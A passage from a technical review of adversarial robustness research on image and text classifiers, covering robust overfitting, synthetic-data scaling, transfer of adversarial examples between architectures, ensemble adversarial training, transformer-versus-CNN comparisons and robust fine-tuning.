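| SVHN, 8 levels | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 56.8% | 48.6% |
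| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This is unusual, because ordinary deep networks rarely get worse on test data when they train for longer. A more gradual learning-rate schedule smoothed the curves but lowered the peak and didn't prevent the decline. Wider networks had higher peaks but also declined.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose that epoch without using the test images. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set.

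Early stopping also changes how some earlier results compare. TRADES, a popular alternative to plain PGD training, balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, and had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They argue that early stopping can match the gains of nearly all the newer methods of the time, so comparing training methods means little unless each one stops at a sensible point.

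Penalties on large weights, blanking out part of each image and mixup all reduced the decline, but only extra data did significantly better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and the ResNet-18's best accuracy under attack rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robustness varied so much between epochs that the average over the last five was only 52.9%, so they still needed early stopping. The benefit of extra data fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more examples, although their proof concerns much simpler data.

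### Synthetic images and the limits of scale

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but an image generator can supply as many more as the compute budget allows. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result was the record in mid-2024, up from 71.07%, though newer networks may well have beaten it. AutoAttack runs four different attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and usually gives accuracies about a percentage point lower than a strong PGD attack alone. The ImageNet figures from Rice and colleagues are older and rely on PGD, so they are a poor guide to the best current results.

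Real images were almost unnecessary. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images.

To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images each, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{q}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{p}$$

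Here $L$ is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training images. FID measures how far the synthetic images differ from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but the third remains however large both become. The third term was 0.56 for one of the best image generators used in the experiments, and would be 0.48 for a perfect one.

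According to the formula, a trainer with more computing power should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so that each roughly triples with ten times the computation. The earlier record-holding model was too large and was trained on too little data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher.

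Scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record network, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which covered a single family of architectures. A better architecture or training method could change the estimate.

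The plateau may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. Assuming people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. An attack on a robust network can therefore change the right answer even when it is capped at 8 brightness levels. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

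The human figure is rough because it comes from only three raters, all of them authors. They also misjudged more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of their errors probably come from CIFAR-10's tiny, blurry pictures. But invalid images explain at most 7 of the 26 points the network loses, and most of its errors are on images people can still recognise.

### Outside the training attack

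The robustness from online training depends on the limits on attacks during training. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a cap of 0.3 did equally well or better against attacks with smaller caps, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3. Similarly, TextFooler's looser rules undid most of BERT's gain from A2T training.

A better search can find errors that the training attack missed, even within the same limits. After online training on TextFooler, Ivgi and Berant's IMDB model scored 84.2% under TextFooler but 69.7% under BFF, which could make exactly the same substitutions. After online training on BFF, it scored 79.0% under BFF and at least that under the other three attacks they tried, including a genetic algorithm not used in training.

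## Can examples from one architecture make another robust?

Training a network on examples built against another network would save much of the work of online training, and the network being trained couldn't distort the gradients used to build them. But examples built against one architecture can fool another without being useful for training it. The network may learn to withstand all of them and still fail when attacked directly.

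### Transfer between image classifiers

Adversarial examples transfer well between similar architectures and unevenly between others. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families and tested each network's adversarial examples on the other 17. Most of the families were convolutional networks that differ in how they connect their layers. With a multi-step attack, examples built against a ResNet, a DenseNet or a VGG network fooled networks of the same family but a different depth close to 100% of the time, but they often did much worse against other families.

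VGG, an older and simpler design, was the exception. Its examples transferred well to all the other families, but theirs didn't always transfer well to VGG. For instance, examples from VGG 16 were highly effective against Inception v2, but those from Inception v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. Su and colleagues suggest that later designs share VGG's weaknesses because they all build on its plain stack of convolutions.

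The near-100% rates come from a very large cap on brightness changes, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255. Transfer fell as the cap shrank. FGSM transferred best and Carlini-Wagner worst, perhaps because Carlini-Wagner finds a minimal change, which a slightly different model may tolerate.

Vision transformers differ more from these networks because they cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, instead of sliding filters across it. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and BiT models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on a much larger image collection. The table gives the share of examples that fooled each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel changes capped at 8 levels. For each pair of source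 and tested networks, it uses the most successful of three attacks. Where the two are the same, the examples come from a separately trained copy.

| Examples built against | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | BiT (R50x1) | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | 89.6% | 42.5% | 14.8% |
| BiT (R50x1) | 5.7% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 22.3% | 85.7% |

Examples from the transformer fooled BiT more than seven times as often as BiT's examples fooled the transformer. The imbalance was smaller on ImageNet, where the rates were 34.3% and 11.8%, respectively.

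Architecture can't explain all of this. BiT and ResNet-164 are both convolutional, yet examples made for one rarely fooled the other. On ImageNet, examples transferred between two BiT networks of different sizes only 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for two ordinary ResNets. Transfer rates between two versions of the same transformer that took images of different sizes were only 64.5% and 43.4%. Pretraining, network size and image size probably all play a part.

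### Transfer between text classifiers

Text attacks transfer less reliably, even between models in the same family. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The researchers kept 500 successful PWWS examples from each source model and ran them through the other models. These are the average transfer rates on AG News.

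| Examples built against | LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Examples from the BERT family fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as examples from LSTMs fooled the BERT family. Yuan and colleagues think this is because BERT models are pretrained on a lot of text and spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words is less likely to change their prediction.

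They also tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of other design choices. As a baseline, they measured transfer between two copies of the same model with different random starting weights. Changing only the architecture lowered the PWWS transfer rate on AG News by about 20 points from that baseline. Changing the tokenisation, which is how the model splits text into words, parts of words or characters, lowered it by 29 points. The type of word vectors and the number of layers each changed the rate by less than 10 points.

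With a genetic-algorithm attack, the order was the same, but the drops were only 3 points for tokenisation and 2 for architecture. So the PWWS results don't show that a different architecture reliably blocks text attacks. Unlike most of the LSTMs and CNNs, the BERT models also split text into parts of words, so some of BERT's apparent advantage may come from tokenisation.

### Low transfer raises fixed-set accuracy

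Suppose a developer stores adversarial examples built against ResNet-164, trains the vision transformer on similar ones, and then reports that it classifies 95% of the stored set correctly. This result would not show whether the training helped, because the transformer already gets 95% right without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 0% under the strongest fresh attacks that Mahmood and colleagues ran.

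The same transformer would score only about 10% on examples from a separately trained copy of itself. The choice of source model alone therefore changes the fixed-set score by 85 points. For text, the BERT family would average about 81% on stored AG News examples from an LSTM and 60% on those from another BERT model.

When the retrained model has a different architecture from the source model, it may do better on the source model's adversarial examples because of its architecture rather than its adversarial training. A developer who retrains BERT on examples that fooled an LSTM, or a transformer on examples that fooled a ResNet, should first test an ordinarily trained model of the new architecture on the same examples. Only an improvement over that score could come from adversarial training.

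Two architectures can also have many adversarial examples in common even when transfer between them is low. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a defence that picks either a vision transformer or a BiT network at random for each image. On ImageNet, examples built against the transformer always fooled the transformer but fooled BiT only 26.3% of the time. Against those examples, the defence would be right on about 37% of images. They then wrote an attack that follows a weighted blend of both networks' gradients, and it succeeded against the defence 91.8% of the time. The first attack found fewer examples that fooled both networks because it was optimised to fool only the transformer.

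The pair was more useful against attackers who couldn't see the weights. One such attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training data, labelled it by querying the pair, trained a substitute network on those labels, and made adversarial images against the substitute. The pair still classified 57% of these images correctly, 26 percentage points more than a single model did.

Yuan and colleagues also found that attacking a small group of different text classifiers together gave examples that transferred much better than those from a single model. They derived word-replacement rules from these examples, and some of the news stories altered by the rules fooled all 63 classifiers. In one story, replacing "cut" with "contract" was enough.

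### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues put borrowed examples to work in training. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, was meant to stop a network from lowering its loss by making its own one-step attack weaker. For each batch, the trainer picks a source model at random, either the network in training or one of $K$ networks that were trained earlier and no longer change. It then replaces half the images with one-step examples built against that source. On this half of the data, training minimises

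$$\frac{1}{K+1}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_k(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta_\theta(x)$ is the change found against the current weights $\theta$, and $\delta_k(x)$ is the change found against fixed network $k$. Distorting the current network's gradient, known as gradient masking, can weaken $\delta_\theta(x)$ but does not affect any $\delta_k(x)$. The current network can reduce its loss on the fixed networks' examples only by classifying them correctly. With two fixed networks, these examples make up two thirds of the adversarial examples, so gradient masking lowers the training loss much less than in plain FGSM training.

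But every $\delta_k(x)$ stays the same throughout training, as in offline training, and the borrowed examples cover only a few points in the allowed set. The trainer could compute the borrowed gradients once and store them, which is why the method takes little compute.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 on its own examples and on those from a fixed Inception v3 and a ResNet. A second version added an Inception ResNet v2 as a third source. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 with two fixed sources. For the black-box test, they generated examples against three networks not used in training. The last column below shows the highest error rate across 20 such attacks, with a cap of 16 levels.

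| Network | Sources of training examples | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Highest black-box error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | itself and two others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | itself and three others | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
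| Inception ResNet v2 | itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | itself and two others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training with adversarial examples from other networks lowered the highest black-box error by about seven percentage points for both architectures, compared with training on the network's own examples alone. The protection extended to attacks from source models not used in training. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst of the 20 attacks raised error only seven points above the clean error.

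Using several architectures seems to have mattered less than using any fixed source at all. Adding a third source reduced Inception v3's black-box error by only 0.6 points. In a similar experiment with four small MNIST architectures, a single fixed copy of the *same* architecture was often enough. It cut one network's highest black-box error from 29.3% to 17.2%, and three architectures cut it only slightly more, to 14.5%. In one exception, a same-architecture copy raised a network's error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while three architectures lowered it to 29.8%. Averaged over all the attacks, three sources worked best for all four networks.

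Training on examples from other networks did little or nothing to protect the network against white-box attacks, which target it directly. Tramèr and colleagues give no separate figures for the multi-step attack or the one-step attack with a random start, but they describe the error rates as similar to those of the network trained only on its own examples, which both attacks fooled most of the time.

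Even the white-box one-step error rose, from 26.6% to 43.3% with three extra sources. This was partly because the network saw fewer of its own examples, and partly because its gradients were less misleading, which made the attack more effective. One step now reached 18% of the loss from a multi-step attack, up from 7% after training on its own examples alone and close to the level of an ordinary Inception v3. Ensemble training had removed much of the gradient masking but hadn't made the network robust to white-box attacks.

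### Later attacks on the ensemble-trained networks

The method did very well at first, when the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences. Entrants had to withstand one another's black-box attacks. The model averaged 95.3% on attacked images from a deliberately easy set, compared with 97.9% on the unaltered versions. Most of the top defences in the final round built on it.

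However, a high average could include very poor results against individual attacks. The final winner also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which randomly changed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, never fell below 53.6%, even though some attackers had targeted that network with full access to its weights.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a network which withstands the borrowed examples it was trained on will also have limited error against a new black-box attacker, provided the attacker is not much stronger than the sources used in training. Later attackers were much stronger. They added momentum to the gradient steps, computed gradients on varied copies of the image, or made more use of gradients that flow through a residual network's shortcut connections. The last method, published by Dongxian Wu and colleagues in 2020, raised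 the error of the most robust ensemble-trained network from at most 27.0% in the original black-box tests to 78%, with the same cap of 16 levels.

This was still a transfer attack, so the earlier result had depended on the 2017 attacks transferring poorly. Ensemble training still helped somewhat against the new attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues wrote in an April 2020 update that multi-step adversarial training had superseded it. By then, other researchers had made multi-step training work on ImageNet, and it was the leading defense against both white-box and black-box attacks.

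### Examples from robust networks

The source models in ensemble training were ordinary networks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found on ImageNet that robust networks can produce examples that transfer much better. They adversarially trained a version of each of 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, using every backward pass to update both the weights and the changes to the images. To measure transfer, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

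For each source, they attacked 2,000 images, with perturbations capped at 16 levels. Their attack takes several steps with momentum, and at each step it averages the gradients over a set of darkened copies of the image. The table shows the targets' accuracy, averaged over individual pairs. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Source → target | Ordinary → ordinary | Robust → ordinary | Ordinary → robust | Robust → robust |
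|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 26.6% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

The robust targets classified about 64% of clean images correctly. Examples from ordinary networks lowered this only to 48%, while examples from other robust networks lowered it to 13%. Robust sources produced more effective examples both within and between the two kinds of architecture, with one exception. In transfer from a transformer to an ordinary transformer, the ordinary source's examples were more effective, but that result comes from a single pair of architectures.

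Awad and colleagues think that robust networks rely on features that other networks share. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to a robust DenseNet highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while those for an ordinary DenseNet highlighted feather texture and patches of background. The explanation is plausible, but a few such maps can't show that shared features cause the transfer.

They also argue that widespread adversarial training could make everyone's models easier to attack. Their numbers are weaker support for this, because they trained the robust networks against changes of at most 2 levels but attacked them with changes of up to 16. The basic pattern does hold within a network's own threat model, though. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at its training cap, it also lost far more accuracy to examples from a second PGD-trained copy than to examples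 from an ordinarily trained one.

Adversarial training seems to make a model a better source of transferable examples only when it leaves the model's gradients reliable. In the ImageNet results from Tramèr and colleagues, adversarially trained networks usually produced examples that transferred *worse*, and those networks had the misleading gradients that can come from training on one-step attacks.

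If examples built against robust networks make stronger attacks, they may also make better training examples. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) tried this in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They had noticed that multi-step examples transfer easily between networks trained with the same defence, so in cascade adversarial training, a new network learns from multi-step examples built against an already defended network, along with one-step examples built against itself. They also added a penalty that keeps the network's internal representations of a clean image and its altered version close together. The combination improved robustness to multi-step attacks, which ensemble training had not done, but reduced robustness to one-step attacks.

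## Which architectures stay accurate under fresh attack?

Architecture alone doesn't keep a network accurate under a strong fresh attack. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained only on clean ImageNet images. Both classified about 77% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% once the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. Architecture does affect how much a network gains from adversarial training. A very small network may gain nothing, but among networks of similar size, the training recipe and the amount of data often matter more than architecture.

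### Why robust networks need to be larger

Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network with two convolutional layers, of 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. It could classify digits accurately after ordinary training, but after training on PGD examples it gave the same answer for every digit. That answer is right for about one digit in ten, and no attack can change it. The loss on PGD examples fell as they kept doubling the network's size. It also fell on CIFAR-10 when they made a residual network ten times as wide.

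Robustness requires more capacity (the ability to represent complicated boundaries) because the network has to separate whole regions instead of single points. Suppose a classifier must separate two positive inputs, at (0, 2) and (4, 2), from a negative input at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 1.5 is enough. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.9, which turns every input into a square 1.8 units wide. The squares don't overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it has to bend around the negative square. Any straight line with both positive squares on one side also has the point (2, 1.1) on that side, because that point lies halfway between their lower edges. The point is inside the negative square, so a linear classifier can't separate the squares.

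Mądry and colleagues also found that examples built against other networks became less effective as networks grew. This effect could raise a larger network's score on stored examples, but not its score under a fresh attack.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the size of Inception v3 on ImageNet by scaling the number of filters in every layer from half the usual number to twice. They divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy. With adversarial training, the ratio under one-step attacks rose steadily with size and came close to 1 for the widest networks. Under multi-step attacks it mostly rose too, but never came near 1. Without adversarial training, a medium-sized network was the most robust.

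These results are weaker evidence than those on MNIST because Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples, and a larger network may just be better at gradient masking. They also tried training on multi-step examples, gained nothing, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Size was probably not the main obstacle, though. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a trained ResNet-50, which is about as large as Inception v3, classified roughly 27% of ImageNet test images correctly under 20-step PGD. However, the cap was 5 brightness levels, while Kurakin and colleagues used caps of up to 16.

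### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons favoured transformers, but they often tested a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against a transformer with 86 million. The training recipes also differed, since transformers usually use a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), stronger augmentation (random alterations to the training images) and a different activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). Any of these differences could affect robustness.

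Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet, using adversarial examples from a single PGD step with a cap of 4 levels. They then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with the transformer's GELU.

| Network | Activation | Clean images | 5-step PGD | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
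| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The new activation function closed a gap of nine points under AutoAttack.

The rest of the recipe was harder to match because each architecture did badly with the other's settings. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the images too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. With the convolutional recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but reached only 31.9% under 100-step PGD, almost the same as ResNet-50 with ReLU. Depending on the recipes,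 DeiT-S could therefore lead ResNet-50 by eight points, tie with it or trail it by eight points.

A different attack produced an even larger gap, which again came from the training recipe. Bai and colleagues placed four optimised patches of texture on each image, covering at most a tenth of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training had included CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image onto another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1%, and a second augmentation brought it to 52.4%.

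In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with WideResNets again, using much more data. WideResNets, residual networks with extra filters in each layer, had long had the best robustness results on CIFAR-10. Transformers tend to overfit on such a small dataset, so Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. The WideResNet figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with the same synthetic data.

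| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

With equal data and epochs, the smaller transformer led by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. It had a third of the parameters and needed a little over half the computation per image. This is good evidence that transformers can be efficient, but weaker evidence that they are more robust, because tuning could produce a lead that small. Changing only the weight that TRADES training gives to stability under attack moved ViT-B/2's accuracy between 70.69% and 71.31%, and the table shows the best result. On CIFAR-100, its lead was only 0.07 points.

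Wu and colleagues checked whether their choice of optimiser explained the result. Switching to Lion, which they used for the transformers, raised a smaller WideResNet's accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. ViT-B/2 trained with SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, reached just 75.06% accuracy on clean images.

The top score is more impressive, since it exceeds the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues got from a WideResNet with better synthetic images. But judging by the reported training speeds, the longest ViT-L/2 run, which produced it, needed about 16 times as much computation as the 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2 run and scored 3.6 points higher.

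### Attacks that training did not cover

Bai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues mostly trained each architecture with a recipe that suited it. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), Liu, Tang and colleagues instead trained 20 architectures with the same recipe, running each for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the usual cap. Using one recipe rules out recipe differences as an explanation for the results, but it can put some architectures at a disadvantage.

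They then tested the networks on two more kinds of attack. An $\ell_1$ attack limits the total size of the changes to an image, and an $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Both allow large changes to a few pixels, which a per-pixel cap rules out. Liu and colleagues' $\ell_1$ limit let an attacker move 40 of an image's 3,072 values from the minimum to the maximum. The last column of the table gives the share of images that each network got right under every attack.

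| Network | Type | Clean images | AutoAttack, per-pixel cap | $\ell_2$ PGD | $\ell_1$ PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 77.73% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 32.17% |
| ViT | transformer | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG | convolutional | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
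| Swin Transformer | transformer | 80.44% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet | convolutional | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| ResNet | convolutional | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| CvT | hybrid | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

The residual networks did best under the kind of attack they had trained on and poorly under the others. PVTv2 and CoAtNet showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit to the training attack and that transformers often generalise better. Size doesn't explain the difference, since ViT got 29.24% right under all attacks, while a convolutional network with nearly as many parameters got 12.18%.

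But the type of network doesn't reliably predict individual results. VGG did slightly better than the Swin Transformer, and CvT, which adds convolutions to a transformer, came last. The gap also shrank with more data. On ImageNet, ViT scored 24.77% under all attacks and ResNet 20.08%, a difference of about 5 points, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that many of their weights are close to zero. The argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of classifiers can fit random labels. When it is low, results on the training data are a better guide to results on new data. For linear classifiers, adversarial training adds at most

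$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to this complexity. Here $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ is the number of input values and $\Theta$ is a limit on the $\ell_p$ size of the weights. For CIFAR-10 images, $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55 when $p=2$ but only 1 when $p=1$. A limit on the $\ell_1$ size, which is the sum of the absolute weights, also tends to push many weights towards zero.

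This theory doesn't fit the results well. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights helps a linear classifier against a per-pixel attack, whose damage is proportional to that sum. But an $\ell_1$ attack does the most damage by concentrating on the inputs with the largest weights, so putting the same sum into fewer weights makes the attack stronger. The best transformers had their advantage under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and did worse than ResNet under the per-pixel attack.

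The measurements also suggest that sparsity is only a small part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues counted the weights smaller than 1% of a network's largest weight. These made up 65% of the weights in ViT and 15% in ResNet, which fits their account, but only 12% in VGG, which did much better than ResNet. When they penalised the absolute values of ResNet's weights during training, its score under all attacks rose by only about 2 points. On ImageNet, the share of small weights reached 92% in ResNet and 95% in ViT, but ViT still led.

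### Attention, patch size and activation functions

Changing one part of an architecture at a time gives clearer evidence than comparing whole families. Liu and colleagues did this with CoAtNet, whose four stages can each use either convolutions or attention, the transformer's way of relating patches. With convolutions in all four stages, CoAtNet got 27.64% right under all attacks. Using attention in the last three stages raised this to 30.30%, but using it in only one lowered the score to 26.69%. Even the version with no attention scored almost twice as high as ResNet, so attention can't account for most of the difference between CoAtNet and ResNet.

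Patch size had a much larger effect. Smaller patches preserve more detail.

| PVTv2 patch size | Clean images | AutoAttack, per-pixel cap | $\ell_1$ PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.99% | 38.18% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| 2 | 83.80% | 44.04% | 39.63% | 31.16% |
| 1 | 87.50% | 46.58% | 24.76% | 21.10% |

With the smallest patches, PVTv2 scored higher under AutoAttack than any of the 20 networks in the main comparison, including the convolutional ones. But it lost most of its advantage under the other attacks, where it scored close to WideResNet. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer focus on local texture, as a convolutional network does, so it fits the training attack more closely. Much of the apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks may therefore come from how finely they process the image.

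GELU probably helps because it is smooth. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU has a similar shape without the corner. Adversarial training relies on gradients, and a small step across a corner can change them abruptly. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same benefit with other smooth replacements for ReLU.

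A smooth activation function doesn't guarantee better accuracy under attack. When Kurakin and colleagues tried tanh, a smooth function that levels off for large inputs in both directions, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on clean images and 10 to 20 points on one-step examples. But tanh and the other functions they tried raised accuracy on some multi-step examples. Since one-step training can distort gradients, it's hard to know how much of either result would carry over to PGD training.

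There is less controlled evidence about depth and width. Kurakin and colleagues found that adding two blocks to Inception v3 raised accuracy under a one-step attack capped at 2 levels from 73.5% to 75.4%. Widening the network also helped, but both changes add parameters, so these experiments don't show whether a fixed number of parameters is better used for depth or width. Careful redesign can also improve accuracy only slightly. Wu and colleagues cite a modified WideResNet-70-16 that scored 71.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the standard version trained with the same amount of synthetic data for the same number of epochs.

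### Reusing a robust network

Developers often adapt an existing network to a new task instead of training one from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues tested how much robustness survives this process. They took adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, reset the last layers and retrained those layers on clean images only. The networks stayed robust to 20-step PGD when the researchers retrained only the last few layers. Robustness dropped suddenly as they reset more of the 17 blocks, even though the architecture stayed the same. They conclude that robustness resides mainly in the earlier layers, which extract the features that the last layers use to choose a label.

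These features also gave some protection on new tasks. Shafahi and colleagues took their robust ImageNet network, froze everything except its last layer and trained that layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network scored 88.33% on clean images and 22.66% under PGD with a cap of 5 levels. An ordinary ImageNet network reused in the same way scored 0.01% under attack. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave 53.11%, more than twice the score of the reused robust network. When there were very few training images per class, however, reuse was more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images.

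In one variation, Shafahi and colleagues added five layers on top of frozen features from an *ordinary* ImageNet network, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from about zero to 6.61%. They suspected the gain appeared because the network had fitted its training data so closely that the gradients had almost vanished. An attack with a different loss function, which avoids this problem, reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

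Retraining the whole network on clean images can erase its robustness. To limit this, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the robust network's features:

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert z(x) - z_0(x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $z(x)$ is the current network's list of features for a clean image, $z_0(x)$ is the original robust network's list for the same image, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The table shows results for a robust CIFAR-100 network adapted to CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8 levels.

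| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

The network lost nearly all its robustness when the penalty was close to zero, even though its architecture and starting weights were the same. A penalty of 0.005 kept about as much robustness as freezing the features and was 7 points more accurate on clean images. No setting came near the 45.84% robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

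*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff across 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. The methods range from retraining every weight to training only the final classifier or a small number of parameters. As the models fit a new task, they gain accuracy by learning features that an attacker can exploit.

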